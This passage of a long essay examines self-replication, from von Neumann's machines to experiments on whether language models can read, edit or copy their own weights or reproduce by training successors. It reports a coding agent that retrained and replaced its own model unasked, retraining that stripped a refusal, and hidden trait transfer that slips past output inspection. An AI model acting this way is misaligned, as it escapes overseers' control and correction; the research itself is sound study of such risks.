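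The correction strengthens the case that copying needs no prepared description. If random sampling finds a self-copying program within 100,000 tries, such programs must be fairly common in this language, though they are not common in every language. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also tried SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, in which the shortest replicator they could write took 60 bytes. It spread when they planted it, but no replicator arose from random programs, even in a variant that allows one of 25 bytes. In a version of the language Forth, a single byte can copy itself, and replicators took over almost every run within 1,000 rounds. The likelihood of a replicator arising depends heavily on how much a single command does.

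### Evolution and the separate description

Von Neumann's design has a purpose even when copying is easy, because he wanted machines that could also evolve. In *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, Rocha (2025) draws on the theoretical biologist Howard Pattee and on McMullin to argue that a separate, passive description makes open-ended evolution possible, meaning evolution that can keep producing new kinds of organism without limit.

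In von Neumann's design, altering one mark in the stored description of the payload D yields a new device that all descendants inherit. If the code is rich enough, nothing obvious limits the variety of machines that such alterations can produce. A machine that instead copies its own body can only reproduce what has already been built.

Walker and Davies (2012), in *The Algorithmic Origins of Life*, class crystals, viruses and computer viruses as "trivial" replicators, which rely on their surroundings to do the copying and can produce only a limited range of things. A nontrivial replicator can build any object of a certain class if it receives the right instructions. Walker and Davies regard the separation of instructions from the machinery that carries them out as a hallmark of life, but they accept that trivial replicators can evolve by natural selection.

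The offspring of Laing's machine, unlike those of von Neumann's, also inherit damage to the parent's body, because the analyzer records whatever it finds. Freitas and Merkle cite Peter Silcox's warning that if a random fault disabled the part of a self-inspecting machine that prevents it from evolving, its offspring would lack that safeguard too. In this respect self-inspection makes evolution easier, though the changes would not necessarily be improvements.

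Replicators that copy themselves directly, such as Ray's parasites, evolve in simulation, so inherited variation and selection don't require a separate description. In a run that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues traced, the first replicator appeared around round 2,355, zeros then flooded the soup, and a different family of replicators took over. In their Forth experiments, several varieties of replicator were still competing after 20,000 steps.

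The claim about open-ended evolution is harder to test. Sayama, in *Self-Replicating Worms That Increase Structural Complexity through Gene Transmission*, came closest to a direct test. He adapted Morita and Imai's worms so that when one worm runs into another, it passes on some of its commands. He then scattered fragments at random over a grid of 200 by 200 cells. In some runs, simple worms gave way to a dense cloud of more complicated ones, whose average length and number of branches rose for a time and then stopped increasing.

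Sayama attributes the halt partly to crowding, since patterns on a grid can't shift to make room for larger offspring. The halt is therefore not clear support for Rocha, even though the worms have no stored description. Sayama also cautions that the worms altered one another so often that their ancestry couldn't be traced, which makes it doubtful that natural selection caused even the initial rise. Replicators with a stored description had done no better on such grids. According to Sayama, loops of Langton's type had evolved only by becoming larger or smaller.

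These simulations don't show whether open-ended evolution requires a separate description. The argument that it does is plausible, and living cells fit it well. But the argument concerns what descendants can become over many generations. A program that makes an exact copy of itself needs no variation, and computer viruses spread well even though they are trivial replicators by Walker and Davies's standard.

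### Whether self-inspection hides a description

One could also object that none of these machines really lacks a description. While Laing's analyzer moves along the motionless string, the string does the same job as von Neumann's tape. Tierra's copying loop treats the program's instructions as a row of numbers, just as the copier B treats a tape. If a description is a passive record from which a constructor can build the machine, a machine that stays still while something reads it is its own description. Laing's first design even contains an explicit description for part of the cycle, before the destroyer removes it. He also devised variants that act on each piece of information as the analyzer acquires it, but these still read the string.

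This objection seems correct. Each of these replicators gets the information for its copy by reading a record of its structure, whether a set of signals, a string of components or a stretch of memory. Freitas and Merkle's phrase "replication without description" is therefore too strong. The simulated replicators only do without a *separate* description prepared beforehand.

The difference still matters to anyone who wants to prevent copying. Without its tape, von Neumann's machine can no longer reproduce, but its constructor, copier and controller remain intact and can work from other tapes. Removing a Tierra program's text, however, leaves nothing to run. To stop the program from copying itself while keeping it in use, the processor would have to be able to execute its instructions without the program being able to read them. Von Neumann's grid shows that this is possible in principle, since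 machines there run normally although they can't read one another's cells.

An environment can also prevent replication even when a full description is available. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová, 2025) constructs a cellular automaton that can carry out any computation, including those that output their own description, and proves that it can't sustain nontrivial replication. Computing heads move along a row of cells and mark the ones they visit. A head halts as soon as it comes next to another head or reaches a cell that another has marked. One head therefore can't pass anything to a second one that would keep working, so a machine that computes its full description can't use it to produce offspring.

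### From short programs to trained networks

Laing, Morita and Imai, and Ray each provided a working example of self-copying without a description prepared in advance, which proves that copying doesn't require one. The random soups show that such replicators can also arise without a designer. But these replicators are tiny, and the researchers chose worlds in which self-copying was possible. Laing's analyzer can recognise every component, a Tierra program can search the memory around it, and the programs in the soups have a command that copies a byte.

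A random search that finds a 64-byte program within 100,000 tries has no realistic chance of finding a working set of neural network weights that fills 1.2 gigabytes. Unlike a Tierra program, which can read its own instructions, a trained network ordinarily cannot read its own weights.

Software outside the network can copy the weights as easily as Tierra's loop copies instructions. The network's own arithmetic includes no such loop, so experiments on trained models are needed to determine how much of its weights a network can recover through its own computation.

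## What language models know about their own weights

In principle, a model could learn a description of its own weights during training and store it across those same weights. Like a quine, it could then write out its weights even if it could not read its weight file. Zhang and colleagues find no established evidence that deployed models have access to their own weights, and there are good reasons why ordinary training would not give them a full record of those weights.

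### Why running a network does not reveal its weights

A language model splits its input into tokens, such as short words, parts of longer words, or digits. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the products, and passes these temporary results, called activations, to the next layer.

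Each layer of a network passes its activations to the next layer, but not its weights. If a layer multiplies an incoming 4 by a weight of 3, the next layer receives only 12, which could also be 6 times 2. In a large network, each result combines many such products, so it reveals even less about any one weight. An engineer could work out a layer's weights by feeding it chosen numbers and recording the outputs. A running model can't easily do the same, because each layer's input depends on the text and the layers before it.

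If someone instead gave a model its 27 billion weights as text, they would not fit in its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. Each weight takes at least one token, so a window of a million tokens would hold at most one 27,000th of them. Writing them all out at 100 tokens per second would also take more than eight years.

### How much a model can memorise

Language models memorise some of their training text, so perhaps one could memorise its own weights. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much arbitrary content a model can store. They trained small models on random token sequences, which contain no patterns, so a model can predict them only by memorising them.

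Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 64 × log₂ 2,048 = 704 bits. Once a model has memorised a sequence, it predicts the tokens with confidence, and a compression program that uses those predictions can store the sequence in fewer than 704 bits. The total reduction in bits across all the sequences is the amount the model has memorised. Morris and colleagues kept adding sequences until this total stopped growing.

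It levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight, in models that used 16 bits to store each weight. For a model with 27 billion weights, this gives:

- weight file: 27 billion × 16 bits = 432 billion bits = 54 GB
- memorised content: 27 billion × 3.6 bits ≈ 97 billion bits ≈ 12 GB

By this estimate, the model could memorise less than a quarter of a file the size of its own weight file, even if it memorised nothing else.

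The 12 GB figure is an extrapolation, since the largest model in the capacity test had 20 million weights. Some indirect evidence supports it at larger sizes. Morris and colleagues used their capacity estimate to predict how accurately they could tell which texts a model had trained on. For a model with 1.5 billion weights, they predicted scores of 55, 75 and 95, and measured about 55, 71 and 96. They also describe 3.6 bits as a lower bound, because training may not find the weights that store the most.

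Other experiments give different figures, mostly lower. Allen-Zhu and Li's *Physics of Language Models* (2024) reports about 2 bits per weight for made-up facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) adapts the method of Morris and colleagues to random labels and finds about 0.8 bits. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives 2 to 4 bits. Even at 4 bits per weight, a model with 27 billion weights could memorise only 13.5 GB.

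Storing each weight in fewer bits makes the file smaller, but the file is still larger than what the model can memorize. The table applies the measured capacities to a model with 27 billion weights.

| Bits used to store each weight | Size of weight file | Bits memorised per weight | Total memorised | Source of estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 108 GB | 3.8 | 13 GB | Morris and colleagues |
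| 16 | 54 GB | 3.5–3.6 | 12 GB | Morris and colleagues |
| 8 | 27 GB | 2 | 6.8 GB | Allen-Zhu and Li |
| 4 | 13.5 GB | 0.7 | 2.4 GB | Allen-Zhu and Li |

In every row, the file is at least four times larger than what the model could memorise.

These estimates apply to arbitrary content, so they make it very unlikely that a model could memorise the weights of an unrelated model of the same size. They don't rule out a model whose weights were chosen so that it can predict them, just as a quine can print its whole text without containing a complete copy of it. The simplest example is a network whose weights are all zero. It outputs zero whichever weight it is asked about, so it is always right without having memorised anything.

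A network with N weights predicts itself perfectly if, for every i from 1 to N, it outputs its i-th weight when given i as input. This sets N conditions on N adjustable numbers, so the count alone doesn't rule out a solution. But the same weights must also perform the network's other tasks.

### Networks trained to output their own weights

Chang and Lipson (2018), in *Neural Network Quine*, tried to train a network to predict its own weights. The network can't output them all at once because it has more weights than outputs. For example, a last layer with 100 inputs and 10 outputs has 1,000 weights. Chang and Lipson therefore had the network predict one weight at a time, given that weight's position as input.

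The input caused a similar problem. It needed a separate slot for each weight the network had to predict, and 100 connections ran from each slot, so making those connections adjustable would have created more weights than slots. Chang and Lipson gave the connections fixed random values and did not require the network to reproduce them. The network had 20,100 adjustable weights, so it also depended on about two million fixed numbers that it did not predict.

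Chang and Lipson measured the error as the sum of the squared differences between each weight and its predicted value. Ordinary training reduced the error from 90.16 to 32.10. It fell to 0.86 when they instead repeatedly replaced the weights with the network's own predictions and trained the network briefly between replacements. The predictions were then off by 0.0065 on average. Without the training in between, the weights quickly shrank towards the all-zero solution. They judged the trained network non-trivial because its weights were about as large as those of a normal network, but it still copied itself only approximately.

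They also trained a version to both predict itself and recognise handwritten digits. It classified 90.41% of test images correctly, compared with 96.33% for an identical network trained only on digits, so it made more than twice as many mistakes. After the first few rounds of training, it kept getting better at recognising digits but got much worse at predicting itself.

*Self-Replicating Neural Programs* (2021) argues that such networks hardly count as self-replicating, since they rely on an indirect encoding to match outputs to weights. By Hintze's standard, which allows a replicator to depend on its surroundings, this needn't disqualify them. The trade-off with a second task is a bigger problem for anyone hoping to find a quine inside a language model. Chang and Lipson trained their network specifically to predict its own weights, and it still got worse at this when it also had to do another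 task. Ordinary language-model training doesn't reward predicting weights at all. One experiment on a tiny network can't show that a large self-predicting model is impossible, but it gives no reason to expect one to arise by accident.

### Predicting one's own behaviour

A model could still know something about itself without knowing its weights. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, tested whether a model can predict its own answers better than another model can. For example, they asked a model for the second character of the text it would write after "Near the summits of Mount". If it would write "Fuji", the right answer was "u". The model had to answer without first writing out the continuation.

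Models were poor at predicting their own behaviour until Binder and colleagues trained them on 30,000 examples of it. The researchers then trained a second model on the same examples of the first model's behaviour, and tested both on new kinds of prompt. Llama 70B, an open model from Meta, predicted its own behaviour with 48.5% accuracy, while OpenAI's GPT-4o, generally the stronger model, predicted Llama's with only 31.8%. GPT-4o likewise predicted its own behaviour better than Llama did, with 49.4% accuracy against 36.6%. Training on more examples didn't close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at about 35%.

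In another experiment, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from a different model, with no new questions about itself. On prompts where its answers had changed, its predictions of its own behaviour matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%.

The ability was narrow. Models couldn't predict the length of their responses or the main character of a story they would write. They also had no advantage over another model in predicting whether a user's hint or follow-up question would sway them. Llama predicted this about itself with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted it about Llama with 76.5%.

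In related work, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models to write insecure code, and the models could afterwards state that their code was insecure. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) disputes this result, suggesting that the original training data may already have linked such code with statements about producing dangerous code. If so, a model could give the right description without examining itself.

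Song and colleagues also question the comparison between Llama and GPT-4o, because the two models differ in many ways and any model resembles itself more than it resembles a different one. A fairer comparison would be with a very similar model, such as one with the same design trained from a different random starting point. They tested 21 open models, with 1.5 billion to 405 billion weights, without training them for the task.

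One of their experiments used pairs of sentences that differed slightly, only one of which was grammatical. For each pair, they calculated which sentence a model was more likely to produce and by how much, then asked the model which was better. If models have special access to themselves, a model's answers should match its own probabilities better than they match a twin's. The match was weak, with a correlation never above 0.25, and a model had no advantage in describing itself once the researchers accounted for how similar the models were. A second experiment, on which of two words better continues a text, gave the same result.

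The two groups may both be right, because Binder and colleagues also found little ability before training. The objection about similarity weakens their comparison between Llama and GPT-4o, but it is less convincing against the experiment in which they changed GPT-4o's behaviour. The old and new versions of GPT-4o are very similar, yet the predictions still tracked the new version's behaviour.

Even if Binder and colleagues are right, the mechanism they propose doesn't require a model to know its weights. They suspect that the model works out its answer in some of its layers, then finds the answer's second character in later ones. The model would be using its weights to simulate its behaviour, much as a person can find out how they would pronounce a word by saying it silently, without knowing anything about the muscles involved. This would also explain why the models failed on stories and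 other long outputs, which a model can't produce internally before the first word of its reply.

### Detecting changes in activations

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) found the pattern of activations for a concept, such as text in capital letters, by recording a model's activations as it processed such text and subtracting those for ordinary text. He then added this pattern to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought.

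Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time when Lindsey used the best layer and strength. They almost never reported an injection when there was none. In the successful cases, the model reported something unusual before the concept had affected its text, so it couldn't have inferred the injection from its own output.

Another experiment tested whether a model uses its earlier activations to judge whether it meant to produce a word. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into one of the model's replies, and the model usually called it an accident. When he also injected the pattern for that word into the model's activations from before the reply, the model accepted the word as intentional.

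These experiments are better evidence of introspection than accurate self-description alone. Lindsey notes that a model may correctly call itself "a transformer-based language model" simply because it was trained to. In these experiments, the models' reports changed when he changed their activations. But the ability was unreliable, and the models often added details about their experience that nobody could check and that they may have made up.

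Later work suggests that training can make detection much more reliable. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites a study by Rivera and Africa in which brief training raised detection of injected patterns to as much as 95.5%. The trained models correctly named 71.2% of concepts they hadn't seen in training and gave no false alarms. Newer models may also do better than the ones Lindsey tested, so his 20% is not necessarily a ceiling.

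A higher detection rate wouldn't show that a model knows its weights. Activations exist only while the model processes a text, whereas the weights stay the same from one text to the next. Binder, Song, Lindsey and their respective colleagues asked models about answers, preferences and injected concepts, but never for the value of a weight. A model that scored perfectly on all their tests might be unable to give one.

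### The case that models lack full self-access

Zhang and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from a wider review. In one study they cite, models could estimate their own temperature (a setting that controls how random their output is), but could estimate other models' temperatures just as well. In another, models could monitor only a small part of the variation in their activations. Zhang and colleagues compare a model without access to its weights to a von Neumann machine without its blueprint.

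Full access means access to the weights for a model that is meant to improve itself, and to both the weights and the harness for an agent. Zhang and colleagues give the example of the Gödel Agent, which can change only part of itself because it rewrites its own program code but not the language model that the code calls.

They also argue that a model's description of its weights can only be approximate, since weights are continuous quantities rather than symbols, and that the errors would accumulate over repeated self-modification. This argument applies to networks like Chang and Lipson's, which predict each weight to within a small error, but not to a weight file, which a program can read or copy exactly.

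Their assessment is convincing for a model working alone, but an agent may have tools to open the file. It could then learn about its weights as it learns about any other data on the computer.

### A model that edits its own weights

In November 2026, Fan, He and colleagues gave Qwen3.5 models (with 2, 4, 9 and 27 billion weights) access to their own weights and asked them to get better at mathematics problems (*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, 2026). Each model could write programs to read and change its weights, examine its own activations, and compare its answers with and without an edit. The software blocked ordinary training, so the model had to work out every change itself.

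The models' most visible weakness was often failing to finish an answer within the permitted length. In its most successful session, the 27B model increased one setting, which affects how certain layers carry information forward, by 0.5 in every layer that had it. After this change, fewer answers ran too long, and accuracy on 490 problems the model hadn't seen rose from 57.2% to 63.8%.

This was the best of eight sessions under the same procedure. The model withdrew its edits in five, and another submitted edit produced a gain of 4.0 points. Each session started from the original weights, so the gains didn't build on one another.

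The smaller models did worse. The 2B model made no edit. The 4B model eventually withdrew its edits, which had left it unable to solve any of its test problems. The 9B model submitted an edit that reduced its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability emerges with scale, but their evidence is weak. They report only one full session of this kind for each smaller model. When the 27B model worked with the same answer length as the others, it too withdrew its edit. Its gains came from sessions with shorter answers, which left time for more tests.

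A second task gives clearer evidence of a difference between model sizes. Fan and colleagues copied each model and replaced eight rows of one table of weights in the copy with strong random noise. The damaged copies solved nothing. They then asked each undamaged model to repair its copy, telling it only that some values were corrupt. The three smaller models failed. The 27B model compared the largest weight in each of many tables with the typical weight in that table. The ratio was 1,397 in the damaged table and no more than about 162 in any of the others.

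The model then capped extreme weights in the damaged table and 19 others. This raised the copy's accuracy from zero to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model. Capping the damaged table alone would have raised it to 55.0%.

The values the model wrote in the damaged rows had no correlation with the original weights, even though the model was itself running on undamaged copies of those rows. It didn't try to recall the originals, so this was not a direct test of whether it could. But the repair shows that a model can diagnose and fix a copy of itself by measuring the weights, without knowing what they should be.

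The model also did not have to read the whole file itself. It could run 200 programs, each returning at most 10,000 characters, so it could see no more than 2 million characters of output about 27 billion weights. The programs did most of the reading and returned short summaries, such as the largest and typical values. The size of the context window therefore matters much less when a model can use other software to examine the file.

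Theorem A2 doesn't apply to these experiments, because the researchers supplied the weights.

### An agent that replaced its own model

Fan and colleagues asked their models to edit themselves. In *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published by the AI security company Irregular in September 2026, a coding agent changed its own model without being asked. Its task was routine maintenance on an application that translated plain English into an invented query language. The agent and the application ran on the same model, loaded from the same stored weights.

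The application initially got every test query wrong. Irregular told the agent that users were receiving incorrect results and asked it to fix the problem, without mentioning training or the weights. The agent had access to the application's code, the weights and training software, and it could deploy a new model. It identified the model as the cause, trained it further and replaced the old version. Every later instance of the agent would run on the new weights.

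Agents didn't always do this. They proposed training more often when the weights and training tools were available, and less often when there was a clear way to fix the application's code. Capable models sometimes proposed it even when nothing in the task or the code suggested it, though they were less reliable at completing the whole replacement.

Retraining could change more than the original fault. Irregular showed that a retrained model could absorb sensitive information and later reproduce it without access to the source. In another demonstration, retraining removed a refusal the model had learned. Because the agent and the application shared a model, both acquired the changed behaviour. This resembles inheritance in von Neumann's design, where a change to the stored description passes to every machine built from it.

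The agent needed even less knowledge of its weights than Fan and colleagues' model did. Training software uses examples of the desired output to calculate how to adjust each weight, so the agent could change this description of itself without being able to interpret it. It only had to supply suitable examples and know where the weights file was.

Both studies concern directed changes to a model, not copying. Fan and colleagues' smaller models failed because they couldn't work out which edits would help. Copying a weight file doesn't require that judgement, so their failure isn't evidence that small models couldn't copy themselves.

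## Language models that reproduce by training a successor

A model that can't read its own weights might still reproduce by training another model. Hintze tested this in a closed software environment he calls the box. A program in the box has no network access, can't start other programs and can't open another model's folder, so it can't copy its parent's weight file. His study is therefore the closest thing so far to an experiment on withholding an agent's description of itself.

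### A text that trains the next model

Each of Hintze's models has learned a genome, a short program that it writes out when prompted with "Let there be life!" One generation takes three steps.

1. The box runs the genome as a Python program in an empty folder. The program writes a second program, the trainer.
2. The box runs the trainer on a file that contains the genome. The trainer creates a network with random weights and trains it to follow the phrase with the exact text of the genome.
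3. The box gives the new model the phrase and records what it writes. That text is the genome of the next generation.

Like von Neumann's machine, this cycle uses its description, the genome, twice. The box interprets the genome by running it, and the new model copies it by learning it and writing it out. The trainer performs most of the constructor's functions, and the box replaces the controller. The genome is not a quine, because the box gives the trainer a file containing the genome's text.

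Hintze's basic genome is 1,791 bytes long, and the network it trains has 1,185,409 weights. At four bytes each, those weights fill about 4.7 megabytes, about 2,600 times the size of the genome. The genome is so short because it describes how to learn the weights instead of listing them. At the 3.6 bits per weight that Morris and colleagues measured, the network can store about 300 such genomes but not its own weight file. Only the genome passes from parent to child. Training starts from new random weights, so the child's weights differ from its parent's even when both write out the same genome.

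Hintze followed one line of descent for three generations and took 20 offspring genomes from each model, of which 14, 15 and 14 were exact copies. The others contained wrong characters, because the box picks each character at random according to the probabilities the model gives it. Fourteen exact copies out of 20 means roughly one wrong character in 5,000, but every error was fatal. For example, one offspring saved its model as "ox.tering.model" instead of "offspring.model", the filename the box required.

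Hintze added 1,027 bytes of comments, which Python ignores, to see whether harmless errors are inherited. One offspring had "evs." in a comment where its parent had "ever". All 20 of its children had the same error, and so did all 20 offspring of one of those children.

### Which models can write a genome

Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the basic genome while working as Hintze's coding agent. Hintze then described the box to other language models and asked each for a genome. If a genome failed, he sent the error report back to the model that wrote it, for up to five rounds.

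| Models asked | Number | Wrote a genome that worked for two generations |
|---|---|---|
| Flagship models | 9 | 5 |
| Open-weight models with 14 to 32 billion weights | 7 | 2 (Qwen3.6 27B and Gemma 4 31B) |
| Models with up to 30 billion weights, compressed to run locally | 18 | 0 |

Most models had only one conversation, so a single failure is weak evidence that a model can't do the task. Opus 5.5 counts among the flagship failures only because its provider's content filter blocked the request when Hintze sent it directly. Still, the models with up to 8 billion weights had ten conversations each and none succeeded, so the task seems to require a fairly capable model.

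The networks that these genomes train are not copies of the models that wrote the genomes. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol produced a genome for a one-layer network that can only recite the genome. No flagship model in the study reproduced itself, even if it wrote a replicator.

The experiment supports a limited conclusion about withholding. Withholding the weight file did not stop reproduction, because a designer had supplied another description and training had put it into the model. The box also provided Python, the training software, the computing power and the order of the steps. A model without a genome, alone in the same box, would have had no description to pass on.

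### Selection among genomes

Errors in a genome can be inherited, so selection might improve these replicators. Hintze tested this with a replicator he had deliberately made bad at copying. Its network had about 27,000 weights and learned so slowly that only 5.5% of its offspring were exact copies.

He also changed the genome so that an error could alter the network slightly without breaking the program. The trainer calculated settings such as the network's width and its learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights) from 48 short lines of arithmetic. It skipped any line it couldn't read.

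Each of 100 models received a budget of 40 trillion arithmetic operations. The ancestor used 15.6 trillion to train itself and another trillion for each offspring, so it could produce 24. The box then drew the next 100 models at random from all the offspring without scoring them, so a lineage could gain only by training with fewer operations or copying more accurately.

After 16 generations, 92% of offspring were exact copies. The population had nearly died out earlier, with only 7 to 12 of 100 models working in generations 1 to 3. Two errors account for the recovery. Each deleted a line break, which merged two lines of settings into one that the trainer couldn't read, so neither line took effect. One error made the network slightly wider, and 12 of that model's 21 offspring were exact. The other raised the learning rate two and a half times, and with both errors, 21 of 25 offspring were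 exact. All 88 working models in the last generation had inherited both errors.

In an earlier trial, Hintze had favoured models that replicated quickly. A mutant that barely trained its offspring took 99 of the 100 parent places in generation 17. None of the offspring could replicate, and the population died out one generation later.

Selection could also adapt a genome to an outside task. One genome included a table of 64 letters that steered a simulated catcher, which had to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. Hintze had the trainer vary only these letters. The score rose from about 48% to 100% in 107 steps. Anything not under selection decayed, including parts of the replicator's own code.

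Another of these genomes contained 100 questions with their answers. A model trained only on the genome could copy all 100 lines but answered none of the questions when the box presented them separately. It could answer them only after extra training on each question. Similarly, a model could store a perfect description of itself and still be unable to answer questions about it.

### When the weights are inherited directly

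Hintze also reversed the arrangement and let the program read its parent's weight file. The model wrote a program that loaded the weights, changed a few at random and saved the result as the offspring. The task was again to catch blocks, and the network had 10,761 weights.

He ran 100 populations at each of four mutation rates, for up to 5,000 generations. The highest rate changed about one weight per copy. At that rate, 75 populations died out, because most changes that affected the program damaged its code. At the lower rates, most populations survived, but their average score rose only from 50% to between 57% and 60%, and none came close to a perfect score.

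Twelve populations at the highest mutation rate stopped mutating. In each, the models had begun to write a # in the middle of the line that changes the weights. Python ignores the rest of a line after a #, so the program now copied the weights exactly. This gave the models an advantage, since none of their offspring was broken. When Hintze gave unchanged copies a fitness of zero, all 80 populations he tested died out.

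Whenever a population of these replicators found exact copying of the weight file, selection favored it. Most lineages could not survive variation. An agent that can access its weight file has no obvious reason to reproduce any other way, so training a successor matters mainly when the agent cannot access the file.

### Teaching a pre-trained model

The models in these experiments have learned almost nothing beyond their genomes. A genome for an ordinary language model would also have to pass on what the model learned from its training text. Qwen3 was trained on about 36 trillion tokens of text, which it can't recite. The parent can only produce samples of text for a new model to learn from. AI developers call this kind of teaching distillation, and routinely use it to make smaller and cheaper versions of their own models.

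Hintze tested whether Qwen3-0.6B-Base could reproduce by training a successor. The model is too small to write a working genome, so he first trained it to output a 14,258-byte one. This genome contains two programs. The first, a sampler, repeatedly makes the parent write text without a prompt. The second, a trainer, builds the child, a network of the same design with random weights, and trains it on that text. At each token, the child learns to match the probabilities that the parent gives to every possible next token, which carry much more information than the text alone. At regular intervals, the child also trains on the genome.

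Two billion tokens of this took about two days on an H200, a data-centre processor that costs $100 to $200 to rent for that long, and three days on a consumer graphics card. The child copied the genome well. Of 16 offspring genomes, 13 worked and 11 were exact. But a comparison with its parent shows that it had learned much less of everything else.

| Test | Parent | Child |
|---|---|---|
| Simple factual questions answered, out of 100 | 79 | 28 |
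| Attempts at easy Python functions that passed | 81% | 39% |
| Attempts at medium Python functions that passed | 64% | 14% |
| Attempts at hard Python functions that passed | 34% | 0% |

Hintze also ran seven standard benchmarks and measured how much of the parent's lead over guessing the child had kept:

(child's score − chance) / (parent's score − chance)

On average, the child kept 36% of the parent's lead over chance. If guessing scores 25% on a test and the parent scores 65%, a child at this level scores about 39%. The child kept 78% of the lead on science questions that came with a supporting paragraph, but only 12% on a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. It kept none on the harder of two sets of school science questions, where the parent scored only 14 points above chance.

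The only grandchild came from a child that had trained on 800 million tokens. That child wrote a working genome, which then trained the grandchild on 100 million tokens. None of the grandchild's offspring worked. The cause was probably the short training rather than the extra generation, because a child of the original parent that had also trained on 100 million tokens had no working offspring either. Still, nobody has yet shown a pre-trained model reproducing by teaching for more than two generations.

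### Why the child knows less

One reason is the amount of training. The parent learned from about 18,000 times as many tokens as the child.

The other explanation is that the parent's text is a poor sample of the information stored in the parent. Rare facts hardly ever appear in the text, so one that the parent would mention once in ten billion tokens will probably never come up in two billion. The child's errors fit this explanation. Parent and child predicted the same next token 71% of the time on text that the parent had written, but only 42% of the time on answers to factual questions. The child also reproduced half of the facts that the parent gave with the highest confidence and a quarter of the others. Hintze cites earlier work in which models trained on one another's output lost rare content with each generation, and he expects the same here.

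If the problem is mostly too little training, spending more on training would solve it, but if it is mostly the sampling, more tokens of the same kind will help less and less. Hintze fitted curves to his results to find out which reason dominates. According to his best fit, the child would level off at 0.41 of its parent's lead, even with 100 billion tokens.

The data can't support that ceiling. The curve is fitted to eight children from a single training run. The largest had two billion tokens, and 100 billion is fifty times that. Hintze reports that a straight line fits the benchmark results as well as the curve that levels off. Even at ten billion tokens, his range of uncertainty reaches 0.65. He has better evidence that the child's probabilities will never quite match its parent's, because a curve that stops short of a perfect match fits much better than one that reaches it. But the size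 of the remaining gap changes by more than half depending on whether he includes the smallest children.

The estimates for ten billion tokens are less speculative. A child trained on that many tokens would answer about 57 of the 100 questions and take 10 to 16 days to make. Making a hundred of them on one consumer card would take four and a half years, so an amateur could not evolve a population of good copies.

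Hintze goes further and calls teaching infeasible, for now, for any large model, but the cost rules out only a good copy. The smallest model that wrote a working genome has 27 billion weights, 45 times as many as Qwen3-0.6B. If the cost grows in proportion to the number of weights, teaching a model of that size with two billion tokens would cost about $4,500 to $9,000. The child would be bad, perhaps worse than Qwen's, since a larger network usually needs more training text.

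His method is also crude. It samples from the parent without targeting any particular topic, and it trains the child from scratch. A more refined method could question the parent about whatever the child has yet to learn, and could start the child from a model that someone else has already trained.

### Traits that pass through unrelated text

A student that starts from the right model can even pick up things its training text never mentions. Cloud and colleagues (2025) discovered this effect, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the usual experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They told a teacher model that it loved cats and had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They threw out every answer containing anything other than numbers, trained a student on 10,000 of the rest, and asked the student about its favourite animal. In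 the successful cases, it named cats much more often than before training.

According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), Cloud and colleagues found that the trait passes only if teacher and student share a starting model. Their mathematical explanation is that when two networks start from the same weights, training one to imitate the other's outputs, on any subject, tends to move its weights toward the other's. Networks that start from different weights have no such common direction. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that when this condition was tested with number lists, no preference passed between Qwen and OLMo models in either direction.

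The condition turns out to be less strict than that. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, used families of small models that differ in one respect at a time. They counted the students that named the teacher's animal with a higher probability than any student in a control group, and measured the typical gain among those students. For number lists and models of 160 million weights, they found:

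| What teacher and student shared | Students above every control | Median gain among them, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| The same pre-trained model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Initial random weights, but not the order of the training text | 47% | 6.0 |
| The order of the training text, but not the initial weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

So a shared start isn't necessary, but without one the effect of number lists is usually very small. The effect is larger when the student learns from the teacher's probabilities, as Hintze's child did. With that method, a preference for bears passed in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, and pairs that shared a model had no consistent advantage. But much of this transfer isn't hidden, because the teacher gives the word "bear" a slightly higher probability in many places and the student can learn that directly. When Tang and colleagues left animal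 names out of the training, the transfer dropped sharply. Text on a wide range of subjects can also carry a preference between different models, according to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026).

Subliminal learning is fragile as well. Nief and colleagues trained a student model on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves, with the same introduction at the top of every conversation. After training, the student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with that introduction and 12.9% without it, compared with 8.9% before training. The effect vanished when they trained all of the student's weights instead of a small set of added ones, although Tang and colleagues did get a transfer when training all the weights.

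The shared starting model matters most for replication, because a student that starts from the same model already has nearly everything the teacher has, and the numbers supply only a small part of the difference between them. An agent running on a modified version of an open-weights model could pass some of its tendencies to a fresh download of the original model, through text that looks harmless to anyone who reads it. This is a gap in any scheme that inspects outputs for signs of copying. But most of these experiments are about favourite animals, and a preference is a very small part of a model; nobody has rebuilt a whole model's abilities from lists of numbers.

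### Outside developers as the teachers

In the largest cases of teaching, companies send great numbers of prompts to a rival's hosted model, collect the answers and train their own models on them. These cases do not involve self-copying agents, and the companies do not need the rival's weight file.

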